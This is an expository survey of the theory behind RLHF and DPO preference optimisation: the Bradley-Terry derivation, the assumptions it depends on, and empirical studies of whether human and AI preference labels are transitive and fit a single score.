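# Empirical tests of the assumptions behind preference optimisation in language models

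## The derivation and the assumptions it rests on

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model towards answers like the marked ones. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning.

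Developers mostly use one of two procedures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which spread quickly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

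Both procedures rest on the same short derivation. It gives a formula for the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would assign to its answers, and the formula depends on assumptions about labellers, data and neural networks. Most of these assumptions can be tested by measurement, though it takes some care to work out which parts of the theory a measurement can test.

### Pairs, policies and the reference model

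A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ is the probability of the whole answer given the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. A model viewed as a probability distribution over complete answers is called a *policy*. The theory treats the whole answer as a single choice from a finite but enormous set.

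A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts an apology and promises a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The pair records which answer was preferred, but not by how much.

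Training also needs a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to compare the policy against, normally a frozen copy of the language model taken after supervised fine-tuning. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, and the training objective penalises divergence from it.

### From comparisons to a score

To get from wins and losses to something a computer can maximise, the theory supposes that every answer has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often labellers choose one answer over the other:

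$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. In one explanation of the formula, given by Zeng and colleagues, each labeller perceives the reward plus random noise and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the noise is independent for each answer and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logistic curve exactly.

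**A single score with a logistic link** is thus the first assumption, and it is stricter than it looks. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, put it in an exact form. Take the log-odds of each preference, $f(y,y') = \log\frac{p^*(y \succ y')}{1-p^*(y \succ y')}$. A score exists if and only if, for any three answers to a prompt,

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0.$$

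Circular preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, but consistently ordered preferences can violate it too. Suppose 73% of labellers choose the first answer over the second, and 73% choose the second over the third. The model then requires 88% to choose the first over the third. If only 75% do, the majority choices still give a consistent ranking, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the model for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is not reasonable for labels pooled across many raters.

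The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

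### The RLHF objective

The second stage trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL term is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues say the term keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Both terms are averages over answers that the current policy produces, so in practice the developer repeatedly samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

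The objective uses the learned reward $r_\phi$ in place of the true reward $r^*$. RLHF therefore needs **a learned reward that tracks the true one**, including on answers unlike those in the pairs, because the policy changes during training and the reward model does not. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, count this as one of the two large approximations in RLHF. The other is replacing pairwise preferences with individual scores.

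### The predicted optimum

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt and any reward $r$, define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The second expression takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divides by the total $Z$, the *partition function*, so that the results sum to one. Now rewrite the objective with it:

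$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. Lambert works through the same argument line by line.

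The last step is valid only if the search runs over every possible distribution. In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues specify a "general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call the same condition *tabular*, as in a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for each prompt and answer. Optimising over all distributions until the maximum is reached turns the training objective into a formula for the result.

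The formula is of little direct use for generating text, because $Z$ runs over every answer there is. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes more than $10^{510}$ possible answers of just 100 tokens. With three answers the sum is easy. Let $\beta = 1$:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Predicted optimum | Log of optimum over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
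| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Total | 1.00 | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 | |

C goes from the least likely answer to the most likely, while A still has about 18% of the probability. Staying at the reference gives an average reward of 0.70 with no KL penalty, so the objective is 0.70. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, which reduces the objective to 0.39. The predicted optimum gives an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so its objective is 1.03, which equals $\log Z$, as the rewritten objective requires.

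Even flawless training can make a preferred answer less likely. Labellers choose answer B over A 73% of the time, yet B's probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. An answer gains probability only if $e^{r/\beta}$ exceeds $Z$. For B, $e^{r/\beta}$ is 2.72 and $Z$ is 2.79.

### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

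$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

provided the reference model gives every answer some probability above zero. The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. Anyone who has the two models can compute it. In the example the implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and adding $\log Z = 1.027$ to each returns the original 0, 1 and 2.

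Even without $Z$, the differences are right: B beats A by 1, and C beats B by 1. The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out whenever two answers to the same prompt meet in a subtraction. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but such subtractions. Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, and the chance of a preference can be computed from the policy and the reference model alone:

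$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big).$$

(Between answers to different prompts the two $Z$ terms would remain, and a comparison of implicit rewards would have no meaning.)

One replacement remains. Inside the implicit reward, put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, which gives $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$. Then choose the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

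$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. Training requires no sampling and no separate reward model.

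That replacement of $\pi^*$ by $\pi_\theta$, and of the whole population of comparisons by a dataset, brings in three more assumptions.

The derivation assumes **realisability**, meaning that the model has enough parameters to represent the optimum. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, and changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many answers together. The network can therefore express only a small subset of all possible rewards as implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues show that if the true reward is not among them, DPO settles on a nearby one that is, and which one depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. They also construct a one-parameter case in which the resulting policy is worse than the reference.

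RLHF has its own version of the problem. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF relies on the reward model being able to represent the true reward, while DPO relies on the policy being able to represent the optimum. One condition can hold when the other fails, since developers sometimes pair a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A bigger network may fix this kind of failure, but it doesn't help with preferences that no score fits. Wills and colleagues therefore separate these two sources of error in their bounds, along with a third that comes from finite data.

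The derivation needs **enough labels per pair** to estimate how often labellers prefer one answer to the other, because a dataset records only their individual choices. If four labellers in five prefer one answer, the reward gap should be $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With one label, the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, and even three labels will all side with the majority about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a frequency of 100% requires an infinite reward gap, and that the optimal policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty therefore has no effect. They think standard RLHF suffers less in practice, because developers regularise reward models and so never fit the infinite gap.

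**Pairs that cover the relevant answers** are necessary because the loss does not constrain the others. In the example with A, B and C, if the dataset compares only A with B, the loss reaches its minimum when B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 1. The predicted optimum meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives 0.4% to A, 0.6% to B and 99% to C, even if C is gibberish. In a real network, the shared parameters determine what happens to C, and the derivation does not guarantee the outcome.

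Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give two formal versions of coverage, both assuming that the reference model generated the answers in the pairs. Global coverage bounds the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every answer and every possible policy. In the example the bound is 5, reached by always answering C. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a set KL distance of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF, because RLHF's penalty is computed on fresh samples from the policy and so reflects any drift towards answers outside the data. In practice the pairs often come from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with a public dialogue dataset, and trained a substitute reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

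### What each assumption predicts

An assumption is testable to the extent that a trained model would differ if the assumption were false. Each entry in the table describes the case where the other assumptions hold and training reached its optimum.

| Assumption | Where it enters | What one would observe if it held |
|---|---|---|
| A single score with a logistic link | The reward-model loss | A reward model fitted to comparisons of A with B and of B with C would predict the share of labellers who choose A over C. |
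| Optimisation over all distributions | The formula for the predicted optimum | Across many answers to one prompt, the log-ratio of policy to reference would rise in a straight line with the reward used in training, with slope 1/β. |
| Enough parameters to represent the optimum | The trainable policy takes the place of the optimum | Changing how often each pair appears in the data would leave the final policy as it was. |
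| Enough labels per pair | Recorded labels take the place of preference frequencies | The gap in implicit reward within a pair would level off at the log-odds of the labellers' choices, however long training ran. |
| Pairs that cover the relevant answers | A fixed dataset takes the place of all comparisons | The implicit reward would order new answers from the trained policy as accurately as it orders those in the training pairs. |
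| A learned reward that tracks the true one | The reward model takes the place of the true reward | Human ratings of the policy's answers would rise for as long as the reward model's scores rose. |

### Identities and empirical claims

Much of the derivation is algebra that no experiment can test, including the cancellation of $Z$ within a pair and the rule that score differences sum to zero around a cycle of three answers. Only the claim that labellers' log-odds behave like score differences can be tested.

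The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is partly true by construction. Any policy, whether trained well, badly or on random labels, has an implicit reward relative to a reference model that gives every answer some probability. When that reward is put into the formula for the predicted optimum, $Z$ is exactly 1 and the formula returns the original policy. Every policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, so confirming this for a particular policy tells us nothing about it. A test has to compare the implicit reward with an outside reward, such as a known scoring rule, a separately trained reward model or fresh human judgements.

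The line between algebra and evidence also bears on a live dispute. For any pair, the formula for the optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the optimal policy favours it too. In the three-answer example, raising $\beta$ to 4 gives probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The worst answer is still the most likely and the best is the least likely, although the implicit rewards rank all three correctly. This policy would score zero on a test of raw probabilities but perfectly on a test of ratios to the reference. Wills and colleagues stress that the DPO loss concerns the ratios.

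Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's derivation has a hidden assumption, that the optimum gives preferred answers the higher probability. In cases like this one, where it does not, they say DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. The algebra does not support this. The substitution that leads to the DPO loss holds whatever the sign of the left-hand side, and with Bradley-Terry preferences, accurate frequencies and a flexible enough policy, the loss reaches its minimum at exactly the value that the identity gives for RLHF. Their example does refute the common expectation that a perfectly trained policy must rank preferred answers above rejected ones. A developer who wants that ranking will have to add it as a separate requirement, as their modified method does.

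Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO are equivalent if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the network can represent the best policies. An experiment cannot refute this theorem, but it can show that its conditions fail. If the two methods produce measurably different policies from the same pairs, at least one condition was false, but we cannot tell which from the difference alone.

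## The single score behind preference labels

The assumption that a single score determines preference probabilities through a logistic link is about labels, so researchers can test it without training a policy. It implies weaker assumptions, and some of the theory needs only those.

Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of labellers who choose answer $i$ over answer $j$. *Weak stochastic transitivity* means that majorities never run in a circle:

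$$p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12 \;\text{ and }\; p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{ik}\ge\tfrac12.$$

*Strong stochastic transitivity* means that, under the same conditions, the majority for $i$ over $k$ is at least as large as either of the two majorities that lead to it:

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}).$$

Strong transitivity holds whenever the chance of choosing an answer depends only on the gap between two scores and never falls as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the exact curve. With the two 73% majorities from the earlier example, the share who choose the first answer over the third decides which conditions hold:

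| Share choosing the first over the third | Bradley-Terry | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | fails | holds | holds |
| 65% | fails | fails | holds |
| 45% | fails | fails | fails |

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, classify training methods by the preference model they assume. RLHF with a reward model, DPO, and SimPO (a DPO variant without a reference model) all assume Bradley-Terry. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to avoid this assumption. Its goal is a policy whose answers have a high average chance of beating those of a fixed opponent policy, and that average exists even when preferences are circular. Nash learning from human feedback drops the fixed opponent and aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

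Weak transitivity is enough for a developer who only wants to find an answer that no majority would reject. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that strong transitivity can give better guarantees on how many comparisons a ranking method needs.

### How consistent annotators add up to a cycle

Pooled labels can break even the weakest condition when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Three annotators and three answers are enough:

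| Annotator | Order, best first | 1 or 2? | 2 or 3? | 3 or 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority | none | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each majority preference has log-odds of $\log 2$, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to about 2.08. The Bradley-Terry model requires this sum to be zero. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation that majority preferences can form a cycle to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

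The best Bradley-Terry fit to these labels gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. With equal rewards, the predicted optimum of RLHF or DPO training keeps the three answers in the reference model's proportions, even though the labels show a two-thirds majority on every pair.

IPO is no better for identifying a single best answer, because its result depends on the policy it compares against. Answer 3 is the best reply to a policy that always gives answer 1, while answer 1 is the best reply to a policy that always gives answer 2. The Nash solution gives each answer a third of the time, since no answer beats that mixture more than half the time.

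*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a variant of the Gumbel-noise derivation that helps explain what went wrong. The variant replaces the momentary noise with a fixed personal bias of each annotator for or against each answer, so each annotator is always consistent. The pooled choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model if the biases are independent across answers. Independent biases of that kind would produce all six possible orders of three answers, but the three annotators above supply only three, so their biases are not independent. Real annotators who form groups with shared tastes would break the independence in the same way, though usually less neatly.

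Pooling labellers can also violate the logistic link without changing the ranking. Suppose half the labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for three answers, and the other half choose at random. The pooled shares are 69% for the first answer over the second, 69% for the second over the third, and 74% for the first over the third. Given the two 69% shares, the logistic link would require 83% for the first over the third. Strong transitivity still holds, so a test for cycles would not detect the violation.

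### Tests on AI labels

AI models now supply many preference labels, and researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, which makes its choices easier to test than a person's. Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity in seven open-weight language models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used four sets of 50 items and asked each model to compare every pair within a set:

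- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, from the Moral Machine survey;
- which of two US cities has more people;
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

They asked each question in four wordings and with the items in both orders, sampling several answers each time. For every triple of items, they measured how far the share preferring the top item to the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires, then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall, so they used a null model to estimate how much to expect. They predicted each pair's win probability from the gap between the two items' average win rates, fitting a curve that could take any shape as long as it never decreased and gave 50% at a gap of zero. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve, each with the same numbers of comparisons as the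 real one.

The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The result held when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. Every test then gave a p-value of 0.05 or below, and most gave 0.001, the lowest the simulation allows.

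The size of the effect varied far more than its significance. OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the Moral Machine items exceeded the null model's by 9.2 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.02 points, too small to matter in practice.

The claim that no single score could produce these choices should be treated cautiously for two reasons. First, the null model uses gaps in average win rates in place of gaps in scores, a substitution justified by assuming that scores lie close together. That assumption is doubtful for easy factual questions, where a model may answer almost every pair the same way each time. The second and bigger worry is that the researchers labelled the two items in each question with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every repetition. If a model favours some letters, each pair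 has a fixed bias that repetition does not average out and that would look like intransitivity. Their separate analyses held wording and order fixed but did not vary the letters.

Chawla and colleagues think the violations come from a mixture of consistent orderings, as with the three annotators. They fitted a model in which each choice either comes from one of up to five Bradley-Terry models or, with some probability, is a coin flip. On pairs withheld from the fit, it predicted choice frequencies at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-life and Moral Machine tasks. But mixed orderings cannot fully explain OLMo's choices on half-lives, which needed only one ordering yet had an excess shortfall of 7.7 points. A preference for certain letters is one possible cause.

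*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested AI judges on long answers to real questions, which are closer to the comparisons used in training than jokes and isotopes are. Each judge made every comparison three times at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then counted how often a judge that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred C to A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

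A judge choosing at random would turn half of such chains into cycles, so all three judges are much closer to consistency than to chance. Some of their cycles may come from the order in which the answers appear. When the researchers swapped the two answers, agreement with human labels fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Gemini and Llama also produced cycles at higher rates than GPT-4o. With only three judges and no count of the triples behind each rate, this pattern is only suggestive.

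### Why human labels are harder to test

*LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences, but nearly all of them are useless for detecting cycles. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, through the SHP-2 dataset, which counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher vote score. If A beats B and B beats C under this rule, then A was also posted later than C and has a higher score, so the labels can't form a cycle, whatever the voters' preferences are.

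Sun and colleagues point out that an answer in an ordinary preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. A cycle requires at least three linked comparisons, so these datasets can rarely show one. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, which had gathered 1.7 million comparisons among just 130 models. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate a score for each of those language models directly. A reward model has to predict each answer's score from the answer's features, using what it learned from other answers.

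Even with suitable data, failing to detect cycles would not establish transitivity. Toyoda therefore reverses the usual test by making the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails. For each triple of answers, the test measures the strength of the evidence against every circular pattern, and the test statistic is the lowest value across all triples. If it exceeds 4.23, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that weak transitivity holds. This threshold does not depend on the number of answers. With only one label per pair, however, the statistic cannot exceed 1.39, so the test cannot establish weak transitivity at that level.

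Toyoda tested the method only on simulated comparisons, so it has not yet produced results on real labels. In the simulations, the method's false-positive rate stayed near 5% even in the hardest case, while the rate for an older test by Haddenhorst and colleagues rose well above that. The older test was generally better at confirming transitivity when every majority was only 55%.

Evidence that an individual's preferences can be intransitive goes back at least to Tversky's experiments in 1969. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual explanation, that different attributes dominate different comparisons. A reader might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity. This is a plausible account of how people compare long answers, but it is still unclear how often they choose this way when labelling training data.

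### Disagreement between annotators

Better evidence shows that people disagree in an organised way. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine and found three orderings of whom to save. The first, with a weight of 59%, favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, has no clear interpretation. A single score would average these orderings into a compromise that may match nobody's view.

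The percentages depend on the assumption that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. In simulations where this was true, the researchers reliably recovered up to four groups. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that, without some such assumption, the groups cannot be identified from pairwise labels. For example, the three annotators' two-to-one splits are identical to those from a uniform population in which everyone picks the majority answer two times out of three. Collecting more labels per pair would measure the splits more precisely but would not distinguish the two cases, whereas asking each annotator to rank all three answers would.

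Moral dilemmas probably divide people more than the quality of an email draft does, so these weights may not apply to ordinary training data. But people often disagree about ordinary data too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, reports that labels people produced without AI assistance had 81% agreement on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. If differences in taste were the main cause of disagreement, the gap would probably be wider, so much of the disagreement may be error.

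Some labels may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking whether annotators give the same response later and under equivalent wording, whether their labels predict their actual choices, and whether the labels fit their related attitudes. Developers would drop or redesign items that fail every check and give partial weight to those that pass some. This would help with the coin-flippers in the earlier example, whose labels distort the link without changing the ranking, but not with the three annotators, who would pass every check.

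### Whether the exact curve matters

The logistic curve is partly a convention. If the biases in Sun and colleagues' derivation are normally distributed, the result is the Thurstone model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead. From the pair of 73% majorities, the Thurstone model predicts 89% for the outer comparison, and Bradley-Terry predicts 88%. From two 90% majorities, the predictions are 99.5% and 98.8%. A researcher would need a great many labels on very lopsided pairs to tell the two models apart.

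A more useful check is whether a reward model is calibrated, meaning that among pairs where it predicts a 73% preference, 73% of labels go that way. With one label per pair, this tests only the average across the group. The model would pass even if all labellers chose the response it favours on half the pairs and only 46% did on the other half. Studies that compare Bradley-Terry reward models with alternatives mostly measure whether they pick the right answer, which gives little information about calibration.

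Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to be calibrated. Stretching or squeezing a reward function without changing the order of the answers changes the predicted preference probabilities but not which answer is best. They therefore argue that a reward model should be *order consistent*, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to achieve this. They propose instead an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the log-odds of a win as the score.

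They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six base models and prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model instead of human labellers and added a controlled amount of noise to the labels. To evaluate each new reward model, they sampled 500 answers per prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and looked up that answer's true reward. The classifiers generally did better, and Bradley-Terry models outperformed them only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

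The noise in these simulated labels followed the logistic curve exactly, so Bradley-Terry was the correct model of the data. It still performed worse than the other method when labels were noisy, which is good evidence that the correct link function does not guarantee the better reward model. The experiment cannot show how either method performs on human labels that no single score fits.

The argument also doesn't carry over to training with a KL penalty. Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order, but the predicted optimum depends on $e^{r/\beta}$, and therefore on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the three-answer example from the derivation, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gave answer C a probability of 53%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 put the answers in the same order but give C 89%. Changing $\beta$ can compensate for scaling all the rewards by the same factor, but not for an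 uneven change like this one. A developer who uses RLHF or DPO and cares how much probability each answer gets therefore needs more than the correct order.

Sun and colleagues found that reward models learned more from comparisons between answers to *different* prompts, because the quality gaps were wider and the labels more often correct. DPO cannot use these comparisons, because the partition functions cancel only when both answers share a prompt.

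### Models that allow cycles

If a single score is too restrictive, a more flexible preference model ought to predict labels better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each answer by a list of numbers, $v$, instead of one score. In the simplest case there are two numbers per answer, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

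Swapping the answers flips the sign, as it should. If the second number is the same constant for every answer, the formula reduces to a difference of scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the three answers are spaced equally around a circle, each beats the next and the last beats the first. With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

The researchers tested the general model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each cycle, they picked three answers and judged each pair by a different quality, so that the labels formed a circle. The general model predicted 100% of these labels, against 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. Any strict ranking gets at most two out of three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is near the maximum for a single score, although the researchers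 describe Bradley-Terry's results as close to random guessing. The experiment shows that the general model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences form them.

Results on standard benchmarks are mixed. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model and added a hybrid whose log-odds are a difference of scores plus a cyclic term. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using the best version of each flexible model.

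| Benchmark and study | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

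With the small base model, the general model's lead of 7.4 points shrinks to 0.5 on the newer benchmark, and with the larger base model it disappears. The hybrid keeps a lead of 0.9 to 1.7 points over Bradley-Terry, which is not much more than the effect of minor design choices. For example, removing one constraint from a hybrid with more dimensions raised its accuracy from 70.67 to 71.25 with the larger base model. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's advantage on questions with several equally good answers, but its gain there with Llama was 0.98 points, or one more question out of 102.

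Modelling cycles also probably doesn't explain any of these gains, because neither benchmark contains circular labels. RewardBench pairs one good answer with one bad answer for each prompt, and RewardBench 2 tests whether the model can pick out correct answers from incorrect ones. The extra numbers may instead make the model easier to train or better at representing quality. Huang and colleagues found that the cyclic part of their hybrid did not average out to zero, although the theory behind it requires this, and they acknowledge that it may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking.

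A simple score can predict human preference labels almost as well as GPT-4o. Jahan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the differences between two answers on nine features, including coherence, completeness and grammar. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. It matched 68.3% of held-out labels, while GPT-4o, whose preferences can form cycles, matched 69.4%. The comparison somewhat favours a score, because about 70% of the sample came from votes, and the rule that turns those votes into labels excludes cycles.

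An accuracy near 70% also doesn't mean that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If the model were exactly right, and the reward gaps within pairs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the true reward would match only about 67% of labels. With a standard deviation of 2, it would match 78%.

Policies trained with the flexible models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of training and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a policy's answers with those of a reference system. The general model produced higher raw win rates than Bradley-Terry, but also longer answers, which such judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, its third-round policies had lower win rates than Bradley-Terry's in all four settings, for example 36.1% against 40.0% with the small preference model.

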